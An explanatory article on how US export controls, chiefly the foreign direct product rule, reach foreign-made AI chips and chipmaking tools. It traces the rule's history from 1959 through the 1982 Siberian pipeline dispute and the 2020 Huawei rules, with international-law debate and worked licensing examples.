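# The extraterritorial reach of US semiconductor export controls and the foreign direct product rule

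## How an American export rule can apply to a chip made abroad

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Most industrial countries have them for both weapons and dual-use items, which are civilian products that also have military uses. The US dual-use rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. BIS gets this power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the president to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction, whether by Americans or foreigners.

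The US government claims authority over many chips, chipmaking tools and computers that foreign companies make in one foreign country and sell in another. It does so mainly through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which brings a foreign-made item under US export law because its maker used specified American technology, software or equipment. The rule dates from 1959, and its most important use today is to control who may buy the chips that train and run artificial intelligence.

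### Who makes what

AI computing power depends on a chain of industries, and American companies are strong in some and weak in others. The chain begins with the design of an accelerator, a processor for the large volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI models need. The leading designers are Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, all American, and Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer. Their engineers use design software from Synopsys and Cadence, two American companies, or from Siemens EDA, the American-based unit of a German group.

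A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Its machines come mainly from the United States, where Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are based, from Japan, home of Tokyo Electron, and from the Netherlands, home of ASML. ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. The accelerator also needs stacks of fast memory, which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron, an American company. Packaging, much of which is done in Taiwan, joins the processor and memory into one unit. The chain ends at the data centers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run some of the largest fleets, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are the main Chinese operators. Some operators build abroad, and Malaysia is one of the countries that host data centers for foreign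 companies.

Fabrication is very concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had 75% of the pure-play foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, up from 71% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung had 6%, China's SMIC 5%, Taiwan's UMC 4% and the American company GlobalFoundries 3%. These figures combine old and new manufacturing processes, and they depend a good deal on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, expected TSMC to hold 44% of a wider market that also includes companies making chips of their own design. TSMC also has competitors at the frontier. Intel and Samsung both had chips from their newest generation of processes, known as 2nm, on the market in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Still, Samsung's 6% share suggests that few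 outside customers had moved their orders by the autumn.

People in the field call a stage like this a chokepoint because it has so few suppliers that whoever controls them can deny the product to everyone else. The factories are in Taiwan, so a US law that covered only goods exported from the United States would miss most of the world's accelerators, including most of those American companies design.

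### Exports that never leave America

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, defines the basic terms. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States also counts, as a "deemed export". A reexport is a shipment of a covered item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's user or use within a single foreign country. A company in Kuala Lumpur that sells its servers to another firm in the city has made an in-country transfer, even though nothing has crossed a border.

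BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network, which lets customers use chips remotely, was not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS did not narrow this exemption until November 2026.

US law applies to reexports and in-country transfers only when the item is "subject to the EAR", which means that US export law covers it wherever it is and whoever owns it. Anything physically inside the United States is subject to the EAR, even if it is in transit between two other countries. An item outside the United States can be subject to the EAR because of its origin, its contents or how it was made.

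The simple case is an American-made item, which stays covered by US export rules wherever it goes. If a German company buys a server from a factory in Texas and sells it to a Turkish company years later, the sale is a reexport under American law.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR when its controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. The share is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a short list of countries that includes Iran and Cuba. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 734—Guidelines for De Minimis Rules* requires the seller to classify each American part and count only those that would need a license of their own for that destination. For example, if a $1 million machine contains $200,000 of American parts, all of which count for both China and Iran, its controlled share is 20%, so it falls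 under the EAR when shipped to Iran but not when shipped to China.

For some goods the threshold is zero, so any controlled American content brings them under US export rules. BIS applies the zero threshold to certain encryption technology, to some military goods bound for countries under a US arms embargo, and to several kinds of chipmaking tools that contain an American chip when the buyer is in one of those countries.

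### The foreign direct product rule

The de minimis rule does little to control accelerators, because a finished one may contain hardly any American parts. The American contribution is in the design and manufacturing process, which uses American software, factory machines and the engineering knowledge behind those machines. None of these is a priced component of the finished product. The FDPR covers an item because it was made with this technology, whatever percentage of its content is American.

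An item must meet both parts of the rule's test. BIS calls the part about the item itself the product scope. An item can meet it by being the "direct product" of listed technology or software, meaning the immediate result of using them. It can also qualify if it is made in a plant that is itself the direct product of listed American technology or software, or in a plant with a "major component" that is such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

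The equipment need not come from the United States. A machine built in Japan also counts if it is the direct product of the listed American technology. A modern chip factory has hundreds of machines, and one essential machine of this kind is enough for the factory to count. In most versions of the rule, the item must also be of a specified type, such as an advanced chip. The rules for chipmaking tools also cover some machines merely because they contain a chip from such a factory.

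The other part of the test, the destination or end-user scope, concerns where the item is going or who takes part in the deal. Whether a sale meets this part generally depends on what the seller knows. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by deliberately not asking questions.

BIS has written many versions of this test for different products and targets. Part 734 contained eleven such rules in April 2026. BIS's chart, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), lists each rule's American input, foreign product and destination. The following rules show how much the two parts of the test can vary. One uses the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that may not receive covered items without a license. Footnotes on the list mark the parties under special product rules. Another uses Country Group D:5,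 the group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

| Rule | Foreign-made product | Destination or end user |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Items under national security controls | Specified country groups, which include China and Russia |
| Entity List, footnotes 1 and 4 | Any product of the listed technology, software or equipment | Deals that involve a company with the footnote |
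| Supercomputer | Any product of the listed technology, software or equipment | A supercomputer in China or Macau |
| Chipmaking equipment | Specified advanced tools | Macau and Country Group D:5 |
| Advanced computing | Advanced chips and computers that contain them | Anywhere in the world |

The last row matters most for AI. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips, gave it worldwide scope. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but kept the worldwide scope, as the law firm Morrison Foerster stresses in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

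### Coverage and license

A covered item does not automatically need a license. Until 2022 the product rules were in two places, one of them a footnote to the Entity List that mixed coverage with license requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) moved them all into Part 734, partly to make this distinction clearer, because they determine only whether an item is within the scope of the EAR. Whether the seller then needs a license depends on other parts of the regulations and varies with the type of item, the country, the buyer and the use. If a license is required and no exception applies, BIS judges the application under a review policy, which may be anything from presumed approval to presumed denial.

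These layers can change separately. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its license review policy for certain chips going to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) amended three parts of the EAR, but not Part 734. The same chips stayed under American law and still needed a license, and only the chance of getting one changed.

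### One chip, step by step

Suppose a European company designs an accelerator chip and a foundry in Taiwan makes it with American tools. The buyer is a data center in Malaysia owned by a Chinese company. No American company is a party to the sale, and the chip never enters the United States.

The chip was neither designed nor made in the United States, so its origin does not bring it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). If the distributor had routed the shipment through an airport in Alaska, the EAR would have covered the chip while it was there. The chip's contents probably do not bring it under the EAR either. If, for example, the memory is Korean and the American parts that would need a license for Malaysia make up 2% of the chip's value, that share is far below the 25% threshold.

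The remaining route is the advanced computing version of the FDPR. The foundry's etching machines are built with listed American technology and are essential to production, so they count as a major component under the rule. This satisfies the requirement about how the chip was made, whichever design software the Europeans used. The chip must also be of a listed type, which depends mainly on its computing power. A current data center accelerator is powerful enough to fall well within the list.

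The foundry cannot avoid this by claiming not to know what it has made. Since January 2025, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), an advanced logic chip that a foundry or packaging company wants to ship is presumed to be a controlled data center chip unless the company can show otherwise. The chip in this example is in fact a controlled data center chip, so it meets the product scope. The destination scope is worldwide and therefore includes Malaysia, so the chip is subject to the EAR.

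The shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is a reexport, and in December 2026 it needs a license for at least two independent reasons. First, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia and four other countries unless the buyer is an American company or belongs to one. Second, BIS applies a headquarters test, which requires a license based on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered, regardless of where the chip is delivered. That requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it was still in force, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reported in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A third reason may apply if the data center will supply a large volume of computing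 power to Chinese companies.

Whoever ships the chip therefore has to apply to BIS in Washington for a license and wait for a decision. If BIS grants the license, American law still applies after delivery. Selling the servers to another company in Malaysia would be an in-country transfer, and sending them on to Shenzhen would be a further reexport. Either could need its own license.

If the buyer were Malaysian, the headquarters test would no longer apply, but the chip would still need a license because of the destination country. Before 19 November 2026, the destination would not have triggered that requirement. If the buyer were a French company with a data center near Paris and no Chinese customers, the chip would still be subject to the EAR but would ordinarily need no license. Taking the chip out of the EAR altogether would be much harder than changing the buyer, because the manufacturer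 would have to make it without the listed American technology, software and equipment.

### Authority over people

Besides controlling items, the United States claims authority over what US persons do, wherever they are. The term covers citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the country. For a long time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used this power mostly to restrict help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence. In October 2022 it extended the power to some kinds of work for China's chip industry, a change it mentions in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

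US authority over people and US authority over items can apply independently. An American engineer who services a machine in a Chinese chip factory may break US law even if the machine has no connection with the United States. A Dutch colleague doing the same work could break it only if the machine or its spare parts were subject to the EAR. Authority over one's own nationals abroad is a familiar idea in international law, and few governments object to it in principle. Other governments have found it harder to accept authority that stays with an object through any number of foreign owners.

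BIS states in Part 734 that complying with the EAR does not release anyone from foreign law, or vice versa. A company that faces contradictory orders has to judge for itself which violation would do it less harm.

### Why a foreign company would obey

BIS has no police in Taiwan or Malaysia. The Export Control Reform Act allows BIS officials to investigate abroad, demand information and check where goods ended up, but under Part 734 they must respect the host country's laws as far as possible. Pressure to comply therefore has to come from things the United States controls.

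The United States enforces its export controls abroad partly through fines and prison sentences. The Export Control Reform Act, as Congress passed it in 2018, allowed criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. It set civil penalties at the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction. These penalties worry a company that has assets or staff in the United States, or executives who travel to countries that might extradite them. They are less of a threat to a trading firm with a rented office and no American business.

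The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also add a company to the Entity List, after which suppliers anywhere need a license to send it covered items, or issue a denial order that bars the company from dealing in such items altogether. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American rules and that penalties could include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. In November 2026, BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new license requirements for chips.

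For a foundry, the loss of supplies is by far the worst of these, and worse than any fine in the statute. Its American machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, and without them a factory would soon struggle to maintain its output. The foundry would also risk losing its American customers, which for TSMC include the largest designers of accelerators.

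The same dependence also gives TSMC some protection. TSMC has three quarters of the foundry market, and Washington could not cut it off without also cutting off Nvidia and AMD, so the threat of a total ban is hard to believe. The threat is more credible against a mid-sized server maker or distributor that needs American goods but that the American industry could do without. It is weakest against a Chinese company already on the Entity List, because BIS has less left to take away.

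## 1959 to 2019: the early rule and the Siberian pipeline dispute

Early in the Cold War, the United States could block American exports to the Soviet bloc, but it could do little about similar goods made in Western Europe. It asked friendly governments to take "parallel action" by withholding those goods too. Where no international agreement covered an item, it sometimes asked for assurances. The Department of Commerce's *Briefing Pamphlet on United States Export Controls* (1955) explained to visiting officials that, for goods an ally bought largely from America, an assurance was the only way to know that American supplies were not freeing the ally's own output for Soviet customers.

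In 1959 the department added the first FDPR, which applied directly to the foreign manufacturer. In *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, Voetelink (2023) describes the rule's conditions as they have stood since 1996. The American technology and the foreign product both had to be under national security controls. The technology also had to be sensitive enough that its recipient had to promise in writing not to pass it on to certain countries, and the product had to be going to a listed country. If a Belgian company used such technology to make both a military-grade laser and a kitchen appliance, the rule could cover the laser but not the appliance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Products of U.S. Technology* (2010) restated much the same limits.

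The rule probably stayed narrow because Washington seldom needed a broader one. From about 1950 to 1994 the Western allies kept common lists of strategic goods through a committee called CoCom, which was followed by the looser Wassenaar Arrangement. A product sensitive enough to fall under the American rule would usually have needed a license from its maker's own government anyway. In the 2010s BIS added versions for satellites and lesser military items, but these too applied only to specified products. Teter (2026), in *Out of Control*, writes that the rule operated "without significant controversy" until 2019, but that leaves out 1982, when the Reagan administration widened the rule for less than five months and caused a crisis with Western Europe.

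### The pipeline embargo

In the early 1980s, European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European governments wanted the gas to diversify their energy supply. The European Community (1982) calculated that the gas would meet less than 4% of its energy needs even at full flow in 1990. The American government disliked the project, and the Polish government's declaration of martial law in December 1981 gave it an occasion to act.

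Cogswell (1984), in *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*, describes how the controls grew. On 30 December 1981 President Reagan required a license to send American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, including from third countries. The Commerce Department issued no licenses, so the requirement amounted to an embargo. A European company could not deliver a gas turbine with rotors and blades from General Electric to the Soviet Union. The allies signed a joint declaration on East-West trade at the end of their Versailles summit in June 1982, but French President François Mitterrand soon denied that it would affect French credit policy toward the Soviet Union. Partly in response, it seems, Reagan extended the controls on 18 June to goods with no American parts.

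The new regulations, dated 22 June, did this in two ways. First, they applied the embargo to any company in the world that Americans owned or controlled, even if everything it sold was European. Second, they expanded the direct product rule, which had depended on the written assurance that came with the original export. The rule now also covered oil and gas equipment made with American technical data, or in a plant based on such data, if an American company received royalties for the data or the foreign recipient had agreed to follow US export rules. It applied no matter how long ago the data had left the United States.

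The regulations also applied to contracts already in progress. A manufacturer that stopped work on a half-built compressor would owe the Soviet buyer damages. Brunsvold and Bagarazzi, in *Licensing Impact of Foreign Policy Motivated Retroactive Reexport Regulations*, found that the change impaired existing technology licenses in Western Europe and Japan. American business objected too. The head of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote to the White House in July attacking the measures as unilateral, extraterritorial and retroactive, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

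Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver. The British trade secretary used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which lets ministers forbid companies to comply with foreign trade measures. The French government requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of the Texan company Dresser Industries, so that its compressors would ship, which meant the subsidiary could not obey both French and American law. The US government responded with orders denying export privileges to companies in France, Italy, West Germany and Britain (Department of Commerce, *Orders to U.S. Foreign Subsidiaries*, 1982).

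### What international law allows

A state's power to make rules for people and conduct is called its jurisdiction to prescribe. Outside its borders, a state needs a genuine connection to what it regulates, and lawyers group the accepted connections into a few principles. The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations*, delivered on 12 August 1982, examined these principles and concluded that the June regulations satisfied none of them.

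Territory is the oldest of these bases for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what happens within its borders, but the Community complained that the United States was regulating European companies' sales of European goods from European soil. These companies would need American permission for trade that their own governments allowed.

A state can regulate its own citizens and companies abroad on the basis of nationality, so the two sides disagreed over what makes a company American. The Community relied on the *Barcelona Traction* judgment of 1970, in which the International Court of Justice looked mainly to where a company was incorporated and had its registered office. By that test, a French subsidiary of a Texan company is French. The link was even weaker for licensees, whose only connection to the United States was technology or goods they had bought. The Community argued that "goods and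 technology do not have any nationality", and cited courts in Hong Kong and Antwerp that had refused to recognize American jurisdiction over American goods once they had been unloaded abroad.

The effects doctrine lets a state regulate foreign conduct that causes direct, foreseeable and substantial harm inside its territory. American courts developed it in antitrust cases, where a cartel formed abroad can raise prices at home. The Community saw no comparable effect in the United States from selling a compressor to the Soviet Union.

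The protective principle covers foreign acts that threaten a state's security or the working of its government, such as espionage and counterfeiting the currency. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had separate sections for national security and foreign policy controls, and Reagan had used the foreign policy section. The Community could therefore argue that the United States itself had not claimed to be defending its security.

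International law also recognizes jurisdiction over certain crimes against a state's nationals and over universal crimes such as piracy, but neither basis was relevant to the turbine dispute.

The Community also asked how Americans would react in the same position, noting that US law penalized American companies for joining certain foreign boycotts. It questioned why European companies should have to join an American one. Some licensees had agreed by contract to obey US export rules, but the Community replied that a private contract cannot give a government regulatory power that international law denies it.

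### The Sensor case

A Dutch court soon had to decide whether the embargo excused a company from its contract. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American group, had agreed to sell geophones to a French company that wanted them for the Soviet Union. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help in the search for oil. Sensor refused to deliver them because of the June regulations.

In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (17 September 1982), the president of the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver the goods and set a daily penalty for failing to do so. The court found that American nationality could not justify the embargo, because Sensor was a Dutch company, and that a foreign policy aim did not amount to a threat to American security. It also could not see how a non-American exporter's sale of non-American goods to Russia would have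 direct and unlawful effects in the United States.

The ruling came from a lower court in urgent proceedings and bound only the parties. It also concerned jurisdiction based on a company's ownership. Because the geophones were not American, the case did not settle whether jurisdiction can follow an American product or American technology, which is the question that matters for the FDPR today.

### The withdrawal

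Reagan lifted the pipeline controls on 13 November 1982, after talks with the allies produced an agreement on trade with the Soviet Union. Lifting them ended the attempts to test the controls in American courts.

The American government never conceded the legal point. Kenneth Dam, the deputy secretary of state, told the American Society of International Law in 1983 that successive administrations and Congresses had claimed authority over foreign subsidiaries and licensees when substantial American interests were involved. In Cogswell's account, Dam treated the dispute as a clash of foreign policies that diplomacy should resolve. He offered more consultation and more care with existing contracts, but he did not fully accept that the United States had to balance its interests against those of other states.

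Congress worried more about money. A House committee estimated that the controls on gas transmission equipment had eliminated more than $850 million in export sales and at least 25,000 jobs. It feared that foreign buyers now saw American companies as unreliable suppliers. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment judged that the embargo had damaged the alliance but seemed to have had little effect on the Soviet Union. The House committee wanted to require a new law each time a president imposed extraterritorial controls for foreign policy reasons. The Senate would not go that far. The 1985 amendments protected most existing contracts but left the president's extraterritorial power in place.

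### Can jurisdiction follow technology?

The US government kept its original legal theory, and from 2020 used it against Huawei and then much more widely. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (2024) observes that few international lawyers dispute that states have broad authority to extend their laws abroad. They disagree about whether the use of a country's technology is enough of a connection to justify doing so.

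*Extraterritorial Application of the Export Administration Act of 1979*, a 1983 student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, concluded that Congress had clearly meant the law to apply to foreign subsidiaries and to American goods and technology abroad, but that the American grounds for jurisdiction were generally unsupportable under international law. A control can therefore be valid in an American court and still infringe another state's rights.

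Voetelink, a Dutch legal scholar, makes the best recent case for the FDPR. He agrees with the European Community's 1982 argument that an object cannot have a nationality, and he calls the rule's link to the United States the thinnest imaginable. But he thinks the protective principle can justify the rule, because if an adversary could use a product of sensitive American technology against the United States, American security is at risk wherever the product was made. China has a policy of turning civilian technology to military use, so an AI chip sold to a Chinese company may help China's armed forces. BIS has also cited national security each time it has expanded the rule since 2020, which Voetelink suspects it learned to do from the pipeline dispute.

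He is much less sure about chips than about weapons. He calls it "a big step" from espionage and counterfeiting to the development of AI, and he warns that a state could abuse the principle by defining its security too broadly. The Community's 1982 definition creates a further difficulty because it limited the principle to acts that developed legal systems generally treat as crimes, such as spying. Most countries treat selling a processor to a Chinese cloud company as ordinary business.

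In *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, the American legal scholar Dodge (2023) does not think the protective principle applies. He considers most of the October 2022 chip controls lawful because they regulate exports from American territory or work by American citizens. The FDPR is different because it applies to foreign companies abroad, and he doubts that the origin of technology is a genuine connection.

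The United States has a somewhat stronger argument based on market access. Dodge cites two sanctions scholars, Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert, who point out that foreigners have no right under international law to do business in America. By the same reasoning, Washington could refuse to let American companies sell machines or spare parts to a foundry that supplies China. This would be an exercise of territorial power, and it is also the threat that a foundry fears most. But the argument does not justify everything in the EAR, because a fine or prison sentence for a sale between two foreign countries goes beyond withholding a privilege and punishes conduct abroad.

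Teter argues that international law would probably defer to a rule that names specific items as security threats, even if it applies to many buyers. That deference would cover much of the advanced chip rule. She objects to the Entity List versions, which have no such limit and can stop the sale of an old laptop or a family car to a listed company. The United States lets almost everyone else buy these goods, so it is hard to argue in good faith that they are dangerous in themselves. Her distinction seems the most useful test of the protective principle, which is strongest for a powerful accelerator bound for China's military and weaker when the product is more ordinary or the buyer more remote from any threat.

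Other governments' reactions also matter because customary international law develops from what states do and accept. Dodge noted in 2023 that Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had not protested against the chip rules, whereas the Europeans protested loudly in 1982. The four governments may have stayed silent because they accepted the legal theory, or only because they shared the policy or did not want a quarrel. European objections in 2026 to the MATCH Act, a bill pending in Congress, make the earlier silence harder to read as consent.

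No court is likely to settle the matter. As Teter explains, the International Court of Justice could hear a claim only if the United States agreed. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has no judges because the United States has blocked appointments, so a losing government can suspend a ruling indefinitely by appealing. American courts usually defer to the executive on national security.

### The EU blocking statute

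A government that cannot defeat US restrictions in court can still forbid its companies to obey them, as Britain did in 1982. In 1996 Congress passed laws to penalize foreign companies for certain business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The European Union gave itself a power similar to Britain's that November with Council Regulation 2271/96, known as the blocking statute.

The statute forbids EU companies and residents from complying with the foreign laws listed in its annex, whether by action or deliberate inaction. They must tell the European Commission if a listed law affects their interests. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign judgments based on these laws, and a company that loses money because of them can sue to recover it. The Commission can allow a company to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case between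 Bank Melli Iran and Telekom Deutschland, that the ban applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply.

The EU blocking statute does not cover chip export controls. It applies only to the laws listed in its annex, and the version the EU adopted in 2018, after the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement, lists only American measures on Cuba and Iran. A Dutch toolmaker that turns down a Chinese order because of the FDPR therefore does not violate the statute. The Commission could add the EAR to the annex if neither the European Parliament nor the member states objected. Like Dresser France in 1982, the toolmaker would then be liable to American penalties if it shipped and European ones if it refused.

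## 2019 to 2022: the rule is rebuilt for Huawei and Russia

In May 2019 BIS added Huawei, a telecom equipment company and then the world's second-largest smartphone maker, to the Entity List, along with 68 of its foreign affiliates. It added 46 more affiliates in August. Anyone sending these companies an item subject to the EAR now needed a license, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. But Huawei's own design arm, HiSilicon, designed the processors in its best phones, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Neither the FDPR as then written nor the de minimis rule covered them.

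TSMC said within days that it would keep supplying Huawei. Its spokesperson told reporters that an internal assessment and an outside American lawyer had both found that American software and technology made up less than 25% of its products (Taipei Times, 2019). Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, explained in Caixin Global's *U.S. Companies Find Legal Ways Around Trump’s Huawei Blacklist* (2019) that the FDPR did not block sales of ordinary phone chips either, because it still applied only to items under national security controls.

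American chipmakers used the same gaps. Micron, which has factories in Singapore, Japan and Taiwan, resumed some shipments to Huawei in June after its lawyers studied the rules. Intel also did so. White House and Commerce officials were frustrated. People familiar with the internal debate told Bloomberg that the security hawks behind the listing had misread the existing rules or never understood them.

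BIS rewrote the FDPR, which, as Wolf had noted, it could do without Congress. It could instead have changed the de minimis calculation. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, the 25% count left out American parts that needed a license for Huawei but not for China generally. Counting those parts would have caught many foreign goods with off-the-shelf American components, but probably few chips from a Taiwanese foundry.

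### The May 2020 rule

On 15 May 2020 BIS created footnote 1 to the Entity List and attached it to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates. The rule (Federal Register, 2020) had two product clauses.

The first clause covered anything that Huawei itself produced or developed with listed American technology or software. If HiSilicon designed a chip with American software, the design file became subject to the EAR.

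The second clause covered the chip made from that design. It applied if a foreign factory used essential equipment derived from listed American technology and the chip was the direct product of Huawei's own software or technology, which in practice meant it was built to a Huawei design. The design itself did not have to be subject to the EAR. The law firm Skadden (2020) read this clause as aimed directly at foundries such as TSMC.

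BIS also expanded the list of American technology that could bring a product under the rule to include semiconductor, computing and telecom technology under the lightest controls. The finished product no longer had to be sensitive.

A seller needed a license only if it knew the item was destined for Huawei or a listed affiliate. Foundries could finish chips whose production had begun before 15 May if they shipped them by 14 September.

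Both clauses covered only products that Huawei had played some part in creating, and lawyers quickly identified gaps. ArentFox Schiff's *US Government Hurls Another Export Control Grenade at Huawei* (2020) said that a standard chip designed with American software and made in Taiwan could still go to Huawei if Huawei had played no part in the design. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that the rule also did not cover Huawei-designed items bound for unlisted third parties. A foundry could therefore argue that it could deliver Huawei's chips to an unlisted company that assembled Huawei's phones.

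### The August 2020 expansion

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) closed both gaps on 17 August. It removed the words about Huawei's role from the first product clause and the matching condition from the second. The plant clause now covered an item "no matter from whose design" the factory made it.

Companies had complained that a modern chip combines design work from many firms, so a foundry could not easily tell how much of the design was Huawei's. They had asked BIS to exempt products that Huawei had not wholly or mainly designed. BIS solved the problem by applying the rule regardless of who designed the chip, which made it simpler to apply and far broader.

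Under the new buyer scope, a seller needed a license if it knew that the item would go into, or help to make or develop, any part, component or equipment that Huawei produced, purchased or ordered. Delivering the item to an unlisted assembler therefore no longer avoided the requirement. A seller also needed a license if a listed Huawei company took any part in the deal, for example as purchaser, intermediary or end user.

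The table shows how the rule applied to four sales, assuming each product has little American content and is made in a foreign factory with listed American equipment.

| Sale | After the 2019 listing | After May 2020 | After August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foundry delivers a HiSilicon-designed chip to Huawei | No license | License | License |
| The foundry delivers that chip to an unlisted company that assembles Huawei's phones | No license | Open to argument | License |
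| A Taiwanese designer sells Huawei its standard phone chip | No license | No license | License |
| A factory in Asia sells Huawei a standard hard drive | No license | No license | License |

Sales like the one in the last row later cost the American drive maker Seagate a $300 million penalty.

BIS read the equipment condition broadly as well. It counted any listed equipment used at any stage of production as essential, and it covered unfinished wafers. An industry association asked it to exempt chips made with processes several generations old. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction with Huawei, but it agreed to consider applications case by case if the product could support only 4G or older telecom equipment. It also added another 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, more than half of them cloud computing units, and ended a temporary license that had let suppliers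 maintain existing Huawei networks and phones.

American chipmakers had a commercial interest in the expansion. They already needed licenses to ship chips to Huawei from the United States, while foreign rivals could sell Huawei similar chips freely. BIS wrote that this difference created "an uneven playing field", and the Commerce Department said the change would restrict foreign chips to the same degree as comparable American ones.

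### The American case against Huawei

The US government's immediate argument was that Huawei was evading the Entity List. In the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross accused Huawei of an "indigenization effort" that still depended on American technology. By August, in the department's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020), he accused it of working through third parties. However, the alleged evasion was mostly lawful trade that Washington had not foreseen, because the regulations did not cover the goods Huawei had been buying.

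Ford (2020) gave the fuller justification in *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei*. Christopher Ford was then a senior State Department official whose bureau had nominated Huawei for the list. He first cited the criminal case against the company. American prosecutors had charged Huawei with bank fraud and sanctions violations in 2019, and added racketeering charges over the theft of technology in 2020. His second concern was China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian and military industry. Ford wrote that Huawei sold communications technology to parts of the Chinese armed forces and had ties to state arms companies, and he argued that no export to China could still be considered purely civilian. Finally, he accused Huawei of supplying surveillance technology to Chinese police and to repressive governments abroad. Huawei denied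 that it helped Beijing spy or threatened American security.

Military-civil fusion is the strongest of these grounds for a rule about technology. The criminal charges explain why BIS chose Huawei, but not why it should control a Taiwanese company's sale of a standard part. Teter's objection to product rules that depend on the buyer also applies, because every other Chinese phone maker could still buy the same part.

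Ford wrote that the rule would work because American companies still made many of the best tools for designing and producing high-end chips, even though suppliers around the world offered many kinds of chip technology.

### What TSMC did

TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after 15 May 2020. Its chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July that it planned no shipments after 14 September, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020). Liu also indicated that TSMC would not exploit apparent loopholes in the May rule, which BIS closed a month later, according to China Economic Review's *TSMC falls into line with US export controls on Huawei*. In 2024, TSMC maintained that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, although it had just discovered that chips it made for another customer had ended up with Huawei, according to Fortune's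 *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024).

Complying with the rule cost TSMC little, and its total revenue grew by a quarter in 2020. On TSMC's *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), managers said some short-term impact was inevitable but forecast growth of more than 20% for the year. Other customers wanted the capacity that Huawei would leave empty. TSMC's annual report for 2020 shows that the share of revenue from its second-largest customer, which it does not name but which analysts generally took to be HiSilicon, fell from 14% to 12%. Sales to that customer still rose, from about NT$153 billion to NT$167 billion, which fits with a rush to take delivery before the September deadline.

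A foundry with idle factories might have fought harder or tried to replace its American machines. TSMC also had other business with the US government. On the day BIS issued the May rule, the company announced a plan to build a factory in Arizona with federal support.

### Huawei's losses

Huawei shipped 206 million phones in 2018, according to PhoneArena's *Micron resumes shipments to Huawei despite ban* (2019). The market research firm IDC counted about 241 million in 2019 and 189 million in 2020. Omdia, another research firm, estimated that Huawei shipped about 35 million in 2021. Huawei's annual reports show its revenue rising from 859 billion yuan in 2019 to 891 billion in 2020, then falling by 29% to 637 billion in 2021. The consumer division, which sells the phones, lost half its revenue that year and accounted for about 94% of the company's revenue decline.

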